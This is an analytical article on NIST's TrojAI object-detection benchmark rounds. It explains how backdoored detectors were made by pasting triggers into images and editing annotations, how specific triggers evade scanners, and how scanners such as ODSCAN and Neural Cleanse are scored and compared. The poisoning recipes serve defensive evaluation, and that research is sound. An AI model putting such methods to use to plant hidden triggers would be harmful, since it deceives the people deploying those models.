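Here pᵢ is the average probability of class i. The entropy is high if the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes and low if one class dominates. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network is always confident. If the patterns don't affect its predictions, each class has an average probability of 0.1 and H is 2.30. If the patterns activate a trojan in 90% of the images, the target class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, so H falls to 0.50.

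The organizers trained their trojaned networks to have high specificity, and found that standard scanners did much worse on the networks they had made harder to detect. But they had also trained these networks to resemble clean ones in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to specificity.

There is also a theoretical argument, which Reese and colleagues report from a team at Indiana University Bloomington. The team compares the normal distribution of data with the distribution that a trojaned model has in effect learned, in which images with triggers are more common. The further apart the two are, the easier the trojan should be to detect. If images with triggers practically never occur by chance, the team's bounds imply a distance of about

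d ≈ βp / (1 + βp)

where p is the share of normal inputs on which the trigger would work, and β is the weight of the triggered images relative to the originals. With β = 0.5, reducing p from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces d from 0.091 to 0.048. A trigger that affects only bears has a lower p than one that affects every class. The team argues that p also rises if the trojan tolerates small changes to the trigger, so higher specificity should bring the distributions closer together. This doesn't predict how well any particular scanner will do.

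Cheng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, an older method designed for image classifiers, to try to reconstruct a grey triangle that triggers an injection trojan in one Round 13 detector. Although they gave the method the correct position, size and target class, the resulting pattern looked quite different from the triangle and rarely worked. In image classifiers, by contrast, a pattern that looks wrong can be as effective as the real trigger, because the model may process both similarly.

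Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to specificity, but they also note that detectors produce several kinds of output at once, which makes the search harder. The two causes can't be separated in this case. Their own scanner did find a pattern very similar to the triangle, and that pattern worked on all the test images. A more direct test of specificity would be to change the real triangle's shape or colour in small steps and measure when it stops working.

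High specificity also makes a trojan harder to distinguish from an accidental weakness. Even with their improved method, Cheng and colleagues could often reconstruct only an approximate trigger, with a success rate of 50% to 70%. In another Round 13 detector, they found an adversarial patch that nobody had planted, which caused the detector to label one traffic sign as a similar one 60% of the time. They think the patch worked partly by covering some of the sign. A success rate of 60% could therefore indicate either a trojan or a natural weakness.

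### Whether polygons are realistic

One objection to these benchmarks is that coloured polygons are too simple. A real attacker could choose a much less conspicuous trigger, and a scanner that is good at finding polygons might miss it.

Cheng and colleagues defend patches on the grounds that detectors are mostly used on physical scenes. An attacker can put a sticker on a car or a road sign, but can't easily change the colour of an entire street.

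This is a good argument for patches over filters, but not for polygons in particular. A sticker can show a logo or a photograph as easily as a red square, and an ordinary object can also serve as a trigger. The argument also holds only if the attacker can change nothing but the scene. Someone with access to the camera or the image files could apply a filter to every image the detector receives.

Polygons have an advantage in a benchmark because evaluators can change their shape, colour or texture separately and know exactly what counts as a near-miss. That would be much harder to decide for a photograph of a dog.

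Cheng and colleagues also tested whether more complicated patterns would defeat their scanner. They used detectors trained on TrojAI's artificial street scenes, with four triggers: a red triangle, a hollow circle, an irregular polygon and a picture of a traffic sign. In each case, the scanner reconstructed a pattern that closely resembled the trigger and had a success rate of 100%. However, they gave the scanner the correct target class, which it would normally have to identify.

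## How the clean and trojaned models are made

To make a trojaned detector for TrojAI, the evaluators took annotated images, pasted a trigger into some of them, changed the annotations to match the intended effect, and trained a detector on the result. They then tested the detector with and without the trigger, and could leave it out of the benchmark if it did badly on either test. They made clean detectors in much the same way, but kept the annotations correct even where the images contained decoys.

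### Inserting the trigger

The evaluators used images from existing datasets and synthetic street scenes. The existing datasets, COCO and DOTA (a collection of aerial photographs), already have annotations that list each object's position and class, so the evaluators only had to add a patch. To make the street scenes, their software pasted a made-up traffic sign and a polygon onto a road background. The annotations for these scenes are exact because the software set the position of each sign.

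Only some of the training images contain the trigger. The detector may not learn the trojan if there are too few of these images, and it may get worse at ordinary images if there are too many. The evaluators had the same problem in another part of the program, where they trained software agents to navigate simple game worlds. Reese and colleagues report that the mix of clean and poisoned data tended to have a "sweet spot", which depended on the trigger, the intended behaviour and the training method.

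### Editing the annotations

*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper about another scanner for object detectors, shows a detector that labels a pizza "giraffe" when it has a yellow patch on it. The detector's training data must include pizzas with yellow patches labeled "giraffe". Pizza and giraffe are both COCO classes, so the model presumably comes from Round 10.

The table shows the edits for an invented photograph of two pizzas and a person, with the patch on the left pizza. Both triggers are local. The coordinates are the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box.

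| Object | Original annotation | Suppressing trigger | Relabelling trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pizza, with the patch | Pizza, (0.10, 0.50) to (0.40, 0.80) | Entry deleted | Giraffe, same box |
| Right pizza | Pizza, (0.55, 0.50) to (0.85, 0.80) | No change | No change |
| Person | Person, (0.30, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.60) | No change | No change |

During training, the software matches the detector's candidate boxes to the annotations and counts any candidate without a match as background. If the annotation for the left pizza is missing, training lowers the "pizza" scores of the candidates around it. If the annotation says "giraffe", training also raises their "giraffe" scores. Pizzas without a patch keep their correct annotations, so the detector has to use the patch to tell the two cases apart.

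For a global trigger, the evaluators make the same edit for both pizzas. For an injection trigger, they add an entry with the target class and a box around the patch. They move a box by changing its coordinates. For example, a full shift to the right would put the left pizza's box at (0.40, 0.50) to (0.70, 0.80). They make no edit for decoys.

Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation for a software testbed that includes BadDet's four attacks, describes similar edits. But its regional relabelling attack puts a trigger on every object of the source class in the chosen images. No training image therefore shows a pizza with a patch next to one without, so the detector isn't trained to limit the patch's effect to the pizza it is on. A benchmark that distinguishes local from global triggers needs pictures like the one in the table.

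For relabelling and disappearance attacks, Armory removes the annotations of objects that are too small to contain the trigger, and drops an image if it has no other annotations. The remaining images can therefore contain small objects without a box, which trains the detector to ignore them. If the makers of a benchmark removed these annotations only for trojaned models, a scanner could tell trojaned models from clean ones by how well they detect small objects, without finding any trojans.

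### Testing the finished detector

NIST names two criteria for releasing a model, accuracy and attack success rate, but its description doesn't give the thresholds. Accuracy matters because ordinary errors can look like trojans. If the attack success rate is too low, the trigger hardly ever works and the model behaves like a clean one, but it is still labeled as trojaned, so a scanner that calls it clean would lose points.

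For example, Cheng and colleagues trained their own detectors on TrojAI's synthetic images, with ten clean and ten trojaned models of each type. The trojan was BadDet's global attack, which relabels every object in the image.

| Detector | mAP of clean models | mAP of trojaned models, no trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.849 | 0.847 | 87.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.967 | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 84.2% |

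The trojan reduced mAP by less than 0.01 in each case, but the success rate varied more. The average SSD and YOLOv3 models here would fail a 90% threshold.

For suppressing triggers, it also matters whether the evaluators count ordinary misses as successes, as Armory's measure does.

Reese and colleagues say the maximum of four triggers per model was a practical compromise, because more triggers could also mean more accidental misclassifications.

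### Starting from public weights

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step until its output matches the annotations. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model.

TrojAI's evaluators preferred to train from scratch because they wanted the models to vary. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with very different weights, even if they perform equally well, while those that start from the same public model stay close to it and to each other. A trojan is much easier to find if a scanner can compare a model with its source and look for odd changes.

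For object detection, the evaluators started with pre-trained SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR models from PyTorch and Hugging Face instead of training from scratch. Reese and colleagues say that training from scratch wasn't feasible for some architectures and tasks, and that the object-detection rounds were among the first to use public models. They cite the computing required for language models but give no specific reason for detectors. Computing demands may have been a factor there too, since an SSD has about 35 million weights, a Faster R-CNN has about 44 million, and the evaluators trained more than 1,600 detectors for Round 13 alone.

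Whether training from scratch or fine-tuning gives the more realistic test depends on where the user gets the model. Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as both harder and more realistic, and a contractor who builds a detector to order could train it that way. But the program also considered an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a trojan by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name. Fine-tuned detectors are more realistic for that scenario.

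They also weaken one of the program's original assumptions, that the user has no clean copy for comparison. The public source model is closely related to every model with the same architecture, though it isn't an exact clean copy because the evaluators trained it further.

### The two rounds compared

Round 13 differs from Round 10 in almost every respect:

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
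| Opened | July 2022 | March 2023 |
| Images | COCO photographs | Synthetic traffic-sign scenes and DOTA aerial photographs |
| Detectors | SSD and Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR (synthetic scenes only) |
| Effects | Relabelling and suppression | Relabelling, suppression, injection and moving |
| Training models | 144 | 121 |
| Test models | 144 | 185 |
| Holdout models | 144 | 180 |

The evaluators kept the test and holdout models hidden during the competition. Both training sets are small by the program's earlier standards. The first image-classification round had 1,000 training models, but the evaluators later reduced the number to encourage scanners that don't depend on a large set of examples.

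Readers looking for Round 10's files will find the round under two official names, "object-detection-jul2022" in NIST's data record and "object-detection-aug2022" in the final report.

The backgrounds of Round 13's synthetic scenes come from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and from images of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. NIST lists both sources in its documentation but only Cityscapes in its shorter data record. Each model comes with a file that links every traffic-sign class number to the name of one image file, which suggests that a class is a single design that the software pastes into different scenes. COCO's "pizza" class, by contrast, includes pizzas with different shapes, sizes and toppings.

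This difference is important for the round's design. NIST wanted to answer two questions by comparing Round 13 with Round 10:

- How well do scanners adapt to different kinds of images, such as synthetic scenes and aerial photographs?
- How does a model's spare capacity affect how easy it is to insert a trojan and to detect it?

A network with tens of millions of weights has a lot of spare capacity if it only has to recognize a set of fixed designs, and a trojan could use that capacity without affecting anything else. COCO is much harder to learn, so detectors trained on it should have less spare capacity.

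The effects of image type and spare capacity are hard to separate with these models, because switching from COCO to synthetic signs changes both, and no group of models differs in only one. A better test of capacity would keep the COCO images and vary the size of the network or the number of classes.

Round 13 also introduced a new type of detector, DETR, and two new trigger effects. A fair comparison of the rounds would have to leave out DETR and include only relabelling and suppressing triggers, which leaves few trojaned models.

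Cheng and colleagues' results give an idea of how few. They list their scanner's results by effect for the training models of both rounds together: 52 models with relabelling triggers, 47 with suppressing triggers, 16 with injection triggers and 15 with triggers that move a box. Round 10 had only the first two effects, so all 31 models with the other two must come from Round 13. That is more than half of the round's 57 trojaned training models, and leaves about 26 for relabelling and suppression, including any that use DETR. (The list adds up to 130 models, one more than the paper's main results table implies, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.)

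The benchmarks include no DETR models trained on DOTA's aerial photographs because that training was unstable. Round 10 had no DETR models either, so the only ones available were trained on images with synthetic signs. If a scanner does unusually well or badly on these models, there is no way to check whether it would do the same on DETR models trained on real photographs.

### How many models Round 13 contains

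NIST's documentation and the program's final report disagree about the size of Round 13:

| Split | NIST's documentation | Final report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 128 | 121 | 7 |
| Test | 192 | 185 | 7 |
| Holdout | 192 | 180 | 12 |
| Total | 512 | 486 | 26 |

The data records don't resolve this. The record for the training models lists the number as 128, but so do NIST's records for the test and holdout models. Those two records also describe their contents as "training data", so their text was evidently copied from the training record.

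Better evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who report percentages for each type of detector. These percentages are possible only with certain numbers of models. For example, they tested Neural Cleanse on Faster R-CNN models with synthetic images. It flagged 16.67% of the trojaned models and 6.25% of the clean ones, and was right about 60.71% of all models. The smallest group that fits has 12 trojaned and 16 clean models:

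trojaned models flagged = 2 / 12 ≈ 16.67%

clean models flagged = 1 / 16 = 6.25%

correct answers = (2 + 15) / 28 ≈ 60.71%

The same calculation for the other groups gives the following:

| Images | Detector | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | SSD | 16 | 16 |
| Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 16 | 12 |
| Synthetic | DETR | 16 | 15 |
| DOTA | SSD | 8 | 7 |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 8 | 7 |
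| Total | | 64 | 57 |

The total is 121, as in the final report. Every synthetic group in the table has 16 clean models and every DOTA group has 8, which makes 64. With as many trojaned models in each group, the total would be 128, which is probably where that figure came from. The seven missing models are all trojaned, and four of them are Faster R-CNN models with synthetic images.

Cheng and colleagues mention 185 models, 96 clean and 89 trojaned. They call these training models, but the total matches the final report's test split. If the plan was to have 96 of each kind, or 192 in total, seven trojaned models are missing here too. There is no similar breakdown for the 12 missing holdout models.

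NIST's documentation most likely gives the planned numbers, and the final report gives the actual ones. The evaluators may not have had enough trojaned models that met the release criteria, or they may have removed some after finding problems. The share of trojaned models is 47% in the training split and 48% in the test split, slightly below the half stated in the data records.

### The leftover models

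The evaluators trained 1,605 detectors for Round 13 and included 486 of them (about 30%) in the benchmark, leaving 1,119 unused. The final report lists no unused detectors for Round 10.

NIST (2025) published the leftover models from this and other rounds in May 2025. Some were extras, because the evaluators inserted trojans in bulk and produced more models than they needed. Others failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success, and NIST also mentions "other reasons". It doesn't give a count for each category, so the number of failures among this round's 1,119 leftovers is unknown. Other rounds also commonly had large surpluses. One round on text classification had 15,464 leftovers and 2,664 released models.

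Oddly, Round 13 fell 26 models short of its planned total despite having more than a thousand spare detectors. This would make sense if the spare detectors were clean, since the known gaps are all among the trojaned models. Or many trojaned models may have been too weak or inaccurate to use.

The selection also affects what the benchmark can test. If the evaluators removed trojans with a low success rate, the remaining ones are stronger than a random sample of attempts. A real attacker might accept a trigger that works only half the time, and a scanner that does well on the selected models might miss it. The leftover models could help test whether scanners catch weak trojans, but NIST warns that they "should not be considered high quality" and advises users to check each model's metadata first. A researcher would have to separate accurate detectors with weak trojans from badly trained ones.

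### What comes with each model

Each of Round 13's training models has its own folder. According to NIST's documentation, the main contents are:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| model.pt and model-state-dict.pt | The trained detector, in two formats |
| ground_truth.csv | Whether the model is trojaned |
| clean-example-data | Example images without the trigger |
| poisoned-example-data | Example images with the trigger, for trojaned models only |
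| trigger_0.png | A picture of the trigger |
| config.json | The settings used to make the model |
| reduced-config.json | A shorter version of the settings |
| fg_class_translation.json | The image file for each class number |
| stats.json and detailed_stats.csv | Final statistics, and statistics for each pass through the training data |
| log.txt and machine.log | The training log and the name of the computer |

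A file called METADATA.csv covers the whole collection and lists the settings of every model, and a second file explains its columns.

Someone developing a scanner can use all of this to study how the trojans work, for example by putting the real trigger on a clean image and seeing which candidate boxes change. For the hidden models, scanners had access to the shorter settings file but not the full one.

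The hidden models are now public. NIST published Round 13's holdout models in August 2025 and its test models in September 2025, and Round 10's test and holdout models are also available. Researchers can examine all 918 detectors, but a new scanner's score on them is less informative than a score on models its developers couldn't see.

### How accurate the detectors are

Cheng and colleagues state that the models in both rounds have an mAP above 0.9 on clean validation images, and that the trojaned ones have an ASR above 0.9. The mAP figure is hard to believe for Round 10. On COCO, SSD and Faster R-CNN models normally have an mAP below 0.5 by the standard measure, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Fine-tuning on the same data would probably not double that.

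The figure is more plausible for the synthetic traffic signs, but it doesn't always hold there either. The clean SSD models averaged only 0.849 in Cheng and colleagues' own tests on such images.

The choice of images may explain part of the discrepancy. NIST took the clean examples supplied with each model from that model's training data. If Cheng and colleagues measured mAP on these examples, the result would be too high because the detectors were trained on the same images. A looser IoU threshold would also raise the score.

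NIST's documentation and the final report don't give an average mAP for either round, so the claim can't be checked against them. Until someone compiles the final statistics from the released files, it is safer not to treat 0.9 as a property of the benchmark or as NIST's threshold for accepting a model.

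## How a scanner is scored, and what the score can show

TrojAI scores scanners mainly by cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities a scanner returns, and by ROC-AUC, which depends only on how those probabilities rank the models. Both are calculated from fewer than 200 models per round, and neither accounts for how rare trojans might be in practice.

### A sealed test

A team submits its scanner as a container, a file that holds the program and all the software it needs. NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for teams, says that the server runs the container once for each hidden model, in a virtual machine with no network connection. The container writes one number, the probability that the model is trojaned. If it writes nothing, for example because it ran out of time, NIST counts the answer as 0.5.

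Containers had ten minutes per model in Round 13. NIST's *System Architecture* also gives a limit of 36 hours for a whole run, which is enough for 185 models at ten minutes each (about 31 hours). The ten-minute limit rules out some methods. Cheng and colleagues, who had the same limit in Round 10, report that several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, or 300 times the limit.

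In Round 10, the container could also read that round's training models and the clean images into which the evaluators had inserted triggers, neither of which a buyer would have.

NIST kept the hidden models rather than sending them to the teams, because the program's goal was automated detection and the teams could have inspected the models by hand. According to Reese and colleagues, sending the models out would have let researchers supervise their own software, which often fails when run unattended. NIST also suppresses the container's log messages during the official run so that they can't leak information about the hidden models to the team. For debugging, teams had a separate server, which in Round 13 used only the first ten training models.

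### Cross-entropy and the cost of confidence

The program first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which penalizes each answer according to how far it is from the truth. For n models, it is

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the scanner's answer for model i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. A trojaned model therefore costs −ln p and a clean one costs −ln(1 − p). Lower is better. A scanner that always answers 0.5 gets ln 2, or 0.693, and the target in the earlier rounds was half of that, about 0.345.

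The table shows two invented scanners on the same six models:

| Model | Truth | Cautious scanner | Cost | Confident scanner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trojaned | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | Trojaned | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C | Trojaned | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| D | Clean | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E | Clean | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| F | Clean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
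| Average | | | 0.40 | | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for calling a model trojaned, both scanners classify every model correctly except C. But the confident scanner scores worse than one that always outputs 0.5, because its output of 0.01 for model C gives a cross-entropy of 4.61 on that model. An output of exactly 0 would have made the cross-entropy infinite.

Teams responded by clipping their probabilities, replacing extreme answers with milder ones. If the confident scanner never goes below 0.05 or above 0.95, its penalty for model C is 3.00 instead of 4.61. Its penalty for each of the other models becomes 0.05, and the average penalty falls from 0.78 to 0.54, although the scanner is no better at finding trojans.

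The best place to clip depends on how often the scanner is right. If a scanner outputs only p for "trojaned" and 1 − p for "clean", and is right on a fraction a of the models, its average cross-entropy is −a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p = a. A scanner that is right five times out of six should therefore output 0.83 or 0.17, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.45. To reach the target of 0.345, it would have to be right about 89% of the time.

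Reese and colleagues say that the early scanners often gave the right answer at a threshold of 0.5 but had poorly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent a lot of time adjusting those probabilities. The cross-entropy ranking therefore depended partly on how well each team had estimated its scanner's error rate.

### ROC-AUC and the ranking of models

The program later made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, its main measure. The curve plots a scanner's true positive rate (the share of trojaned models it flags) against its false positive rate (the share of clean models it flags) at every threshold.

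The area also has a simpler meaning, as Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained for readers of medical scans. In the case of trojans, it is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one. To calculate it, one compares every trojaned model with every clean one:

AUC = (1 / (n₁n₀)) Σ S(pᵢ, pⱼ)

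Here n₁ is the number of trojaned models and n₀ is the number of clean models. S is 1 if trojaned model i scores higher than clean model j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise.

The six models above make nine pairs. Both scanners rank eight correctly and fail only on C against D, so both have an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. Their difference in confidence doesn't affect AUC. Clipping improves the confident scanner's cross-entropy but lowers its AUC to (6 + 1.5) / 9, or 0.83, because C then ties with all three clean models.

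AUC avoids the calibration problem because it depends only on how a scanner ranks models, but it doesn't show whether the scanner works at a particular threshold. A scanner that gives every trojaned model a score of 0.011 and every clean one 0.010 has a perfect AUC of 1, yet it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. A buyer checking a single detector has no other models to rank it against, and so needs a threshold that separates trojaned models from clean ones.

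Cheng and colleagues report these leaderboard results on the hidden test models:

| Round | Entry | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ODSCAN | 0.212 | 0.951 |
| 10 | Best of the others | 0.168 | 0.963 |
| 13 | ODSCAN | 0.283 | 0.926 |
| 13 | Best of the others | 0.585 | 0.763 |

Cross-entropy still set the goal in Round 13, where ODSCAN was the only entry to get below 0.34.

ODSCAN's Round 10 scores match those of a scanner that answers only 0.9 or 0.1 and is wrong about 7 of the 144 models. When half the models are trojaned and the scanner gives only two answers, the AUC equals the share of correct answers, which here is 137/144, or 0.951. The cross-entropy would be (137 × 0.105 + 7 × 2.303) / 144, or 0.212. That ODSCAN answered this way is only an inference from two numbers, but it is plausible because its final verdict is yes or no. In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues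 converted that verdict to 0.95 or 0.05.

### Learning from the leaderboard

Teams developed their scanners on the public training split. The leaderboard showed results on the hidden test split, and NIST kept the holdout split to check whether those results were inflated.

The check was necessary because teams could submit about every 12 hours. After each run they received their scores and the numbers of correct and incorrect flags at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If a team changed only how its scanner treats Faster R-CNN models and its score rose, it learned something about the hidden Faster R-CNN models. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent".

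Even a team that learns nothing this way can benefit from chance. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a scanner, each with a true AUC of 0.80. On a test set the size of Round 13's, scores typically vary by about 0.033 by chance. If the versions made independent errors, the best score of the 20 would average about 0.86. Real versions of one scanner share most of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the top score would still tend to exceed the true AUC.

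The program's study of overfitting compared the three splits only for Round 4, which was on image classification, so it doesn't cover the object-detection rounds. Scanners often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. One team's early submissions had very good training results but poor test and holdout results. But test results weren't significantly better than holdout results, so there was no sign that teams had fitted their scanners to the leaderboard.

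NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) had reached the same conclusion. It lists the holdout results of five containers that had met the success criteria and says that "we collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset". Two of the five had holdout cross-entropies of about 0.40. If the target was already 0.345, they met it on the test models but missed it on the holdout models. With confidence intervals of about ±0.12, those misses could easily be due to chance.

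For the object-detection rounds, a rough check on training overfitting is possible with ODSCAN. Cheng and colleagues' results on the public training models can be converted to an AUC, which for a yes-or-no scanner is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate:

| Round | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | AUC on training models | AUC on hidden test models |
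|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 0.972 | 0.951 |
| 13 | 53 of 57 | 6 of 64 | 0.918 | 0.926 |

The scanner did about as well on the hidden models as on the public ones, although the version in the paper may differ from the one on the leaderboard. Only holdout scores could show whether repeated submissions raised the test scores.

A scanner can also be too specialized for its round even if it hasn't overfitted to particular models. Reese and colleagues ran scanners from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's Round 3 scanners did well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4, while another team's scanners became more general with each round. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, therefore warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

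### How much of a difference is luck

The leaderboard gives a confidence interval for cross-entropy but none for AUC. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, which is the typical amount by which an AUC would vary from one random set of models to another:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Here θ is the AUC. Q₁ is the probability that two random trojaned models both score higher than a random clean one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random trojaned model scores higher than two random clean ones. The simple expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions give nearly the same standard error.

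For ODSCAN in Round 13, θ is 0.926, with 89 trojaned and 96 clean models. This gives Q₁ = 0.8622 and Q₂ = 0.8904, so

SE = √{[0.0685 + 88 × 0.0047 + 95 × 0.0329] / 8,544} ≈ 0.021

The same calculation for all four entries gives:

| Round | Entry | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.019 |
| 10 | Best of the others | 0.963 | 0.016 |
| 13 | ODSCAN | 0.926 | 0.021 |
| 13 | Best of the others | 0.763 | 0.035 |

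(With 192 models in Round 13, as originally planned, and half of them trojaned, the last two would be 0.020 and 0.034.)

The standard error of a difference between two independent AUCs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 0.041 in Round 13. The gap of 0.163 is about four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In Round 10 the gap is only 0.012, about half its standard error of 0.025. A single model can make that much difference, since ranking one of the 72 trojaned models below every clean model instead of above them all lowers a scanner's AUC by 1/72, or 0.014. ODSCAN officially placed second in that round, but the gap is too small to show which scanner was better.

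These calculations assume that NIST tested the two scanners on different models, but it tested both on the same ones, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this by using the correlation between the two areas to reduce the standard error of their difference. This adjustment makes the Round 13 result even clearer. It probably doesn't make the Round 10 ranking reliable, because the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for a gap of 0.012 to equal two standard errors.

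A much larger benchmark could settle such close cases. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.951 and 0.963 requires about 2,000 trojaned and 2,000 clean models for each scanner, according to Hanley and McNeil's method for planning sample sizes. Testing both scanners on the same models would reduce this number.

The standard error reflects only chance variation in which models were included in the test. It doesn't account for picking the best of many submissions, or for differences between the test models and the ones a buyer might get.

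### When trojans are rare

Hanley and McNeil caution that the AUC gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, whatever their real proportions. About half the models in TrojAI are trojaned. The share among object detectors that people download or buy is unknown but presumably far lower.

On the training models of both rounds together, ODSCAN flagged 123 of 129 trojaned models (95.35%) and 8 of 136 clean ones (5.88%). If a share π of all models is trojaned, and T and F are the true and false positive rates, then

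share of flags that are right = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

For 10,000 models, this gives:

| Share trojaned | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,767 | 294 | 94% |
| 10% | 953 | 529 | 64% |
| 1% | 95 | 582 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 588 | 1.6% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. When one model in a hundred is trojaned, clean models are so common that even a small false positive rate produces six false alarms for every trojan the scanner finds.

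In that case, a flag still raises the probability of a trojan from 1% to 14%. That may justify inspecting the model more closely, but not discarding it. If the scanner doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to about 0.05%.

The 14% is uncertain because it depends on just eight false alarms among 136 clean models. The 95% confidence interval for that false-alarm rate runs from about 3% to 11%, so with one model in a hundred trojaned, the share of flags that are correct could be from 8% to 24%. The rates also come from models whose answers were public, and Cheng and colleagues could have used those answers when they designed the scanner.

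At this level, a scanner would need a false positive rate just under 1% for half of its flags to be right. Showing that it meets that standard would take a test on about 300 clean models with no false alarms, since a scanner with a 1% rate would pass such a test only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Every split of both object-detection rounds has fewer than 100 clean models.

### What one pooled score hides

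A leaderboard score covers every trigger effect, type of detector and kind of image in the round, but a user may care about one in particular. Someone who uses a detector to spot pedestrians, for example, may worry more about triggers that make it miss a person than about triggers that make it mislabel one.

If every comparison uses the same clean models, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each effect, weighted by the number of trojaned models with that effect. Suppose half of the trojaned test models in Round 10 had suppressing triggers and half had relabelling ones. A scanner with an overall AUC of 0.951 could then have scored about 0.95 on both, or about 1.00 on relabelling and 0.90 on suppression. A scanner that did no better than chance on suppression could have reached an overall AUC of at most 0.75.

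We can learn much less from a lower score when there are more effects. Suppose a quarter of the trojaned models in Round 13 had suppressing triggers. A scanner could then get the runner-up's 0.763 with an AUC of 0.85 on the other three effects and 0.5, which is chance, on suppression.

Cheng and colleagues do report ODSCAN's results by effect, again for the training models:

| Effect | Trojaned models flagged | Share |
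|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 50 of 52 | 96.2% |
| Suppression | 44 of 47 | 93.6% |
| Injection | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| Moving | 15 of 15 | 100% |

This scanner found suppressing triggers about as easily as relabelling ones. It missed three suppressing triggers and two relabelling ones, a difference too small to interpret. The lower detection rate for injection depends on two models. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to more complex trigger patterns, but it could also be chance.

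False-alarm rates also varied between groups of models. ODSCAN flagged 3 of 16 clean SSD models trained on synthetic images, and none of the 36 clean Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO. These groups are small too, but a buyer of an SSD trained on synthetic images shouldn't rely on the pooled false-alarm rate of 5.88%.

Pooling different types of detector can also make a scanner look worse than it is. Suppose a scanner scores clean SSD models 0.2 and trojaned ones 0.4, and clean DETR models 0.6 and trojaned ones 0.8. It separates clean from trojaned models perfectly within each type. But if the four groups are equally large, its overall AUC is only 0.75, because trojaned SSD models score below clean DETR ones. A buyer knows which type of detector they have and could use a separate threshold for each type. An AUC such as the runner-up's could reflect weak detection or just scores that aren't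 comparable across types, and only the results for each type would distinguish the two explanations.

### Scores since the release of the hidden models

NIST released the test and holdout models in stages:

| Models | Published |
|---|---|
| Round 13 holdout | 28 August 2025 |
| Round 10 holdout | 4 September 2025 |
| Round 10 test | 11 September 2025 |
| Round 13 test | 11 September 2025 |

The leaderboard results in Cheng and colleagues' 2024 paper predate this release, so they came from models that the teams couldn't download. A new result on the same files may not be blind, because researchers could have used the models to choose a method, set a threshold or decide which version to publish, and the final AUC wouldn't show whether they had.

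Researchers can still run a fair test by fixing the scanner and its threshold on the training models, running it once on the test models and reporting the result whatever it is. Readers have to trust that they did so, whereas NIST's server enforced the separation between training and test models. A stronger test would use newly trained object detectors that someone else keeps hidden. It could also include many more clean models to measure the false positive rate more precisely.

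## Finding trojans by reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. It starts with clean images and an arbitrary patch, then changes the patch in small steps until the detector makes errors. If the finished patch works too well to be an accident, the scanner classifies the model as trojaned. Scanners that used this approach got the best scores in both object-detection rounds.

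### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), developed the basic method for image classifiers. They describe a patch with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a value from 0 to 1 that determines how much of that colour replaces the original. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the patch covers it completely. For each class that might be the attacker's target, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimize

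average of [−ln q(x′)] + β Σ m

Here q is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class, averaged over a set of clean images. The first term is small if the patch works, and the second if it covers few pixels. The constant β sets the balance between them. A classifier's probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to change each number to reduce the total. The program takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

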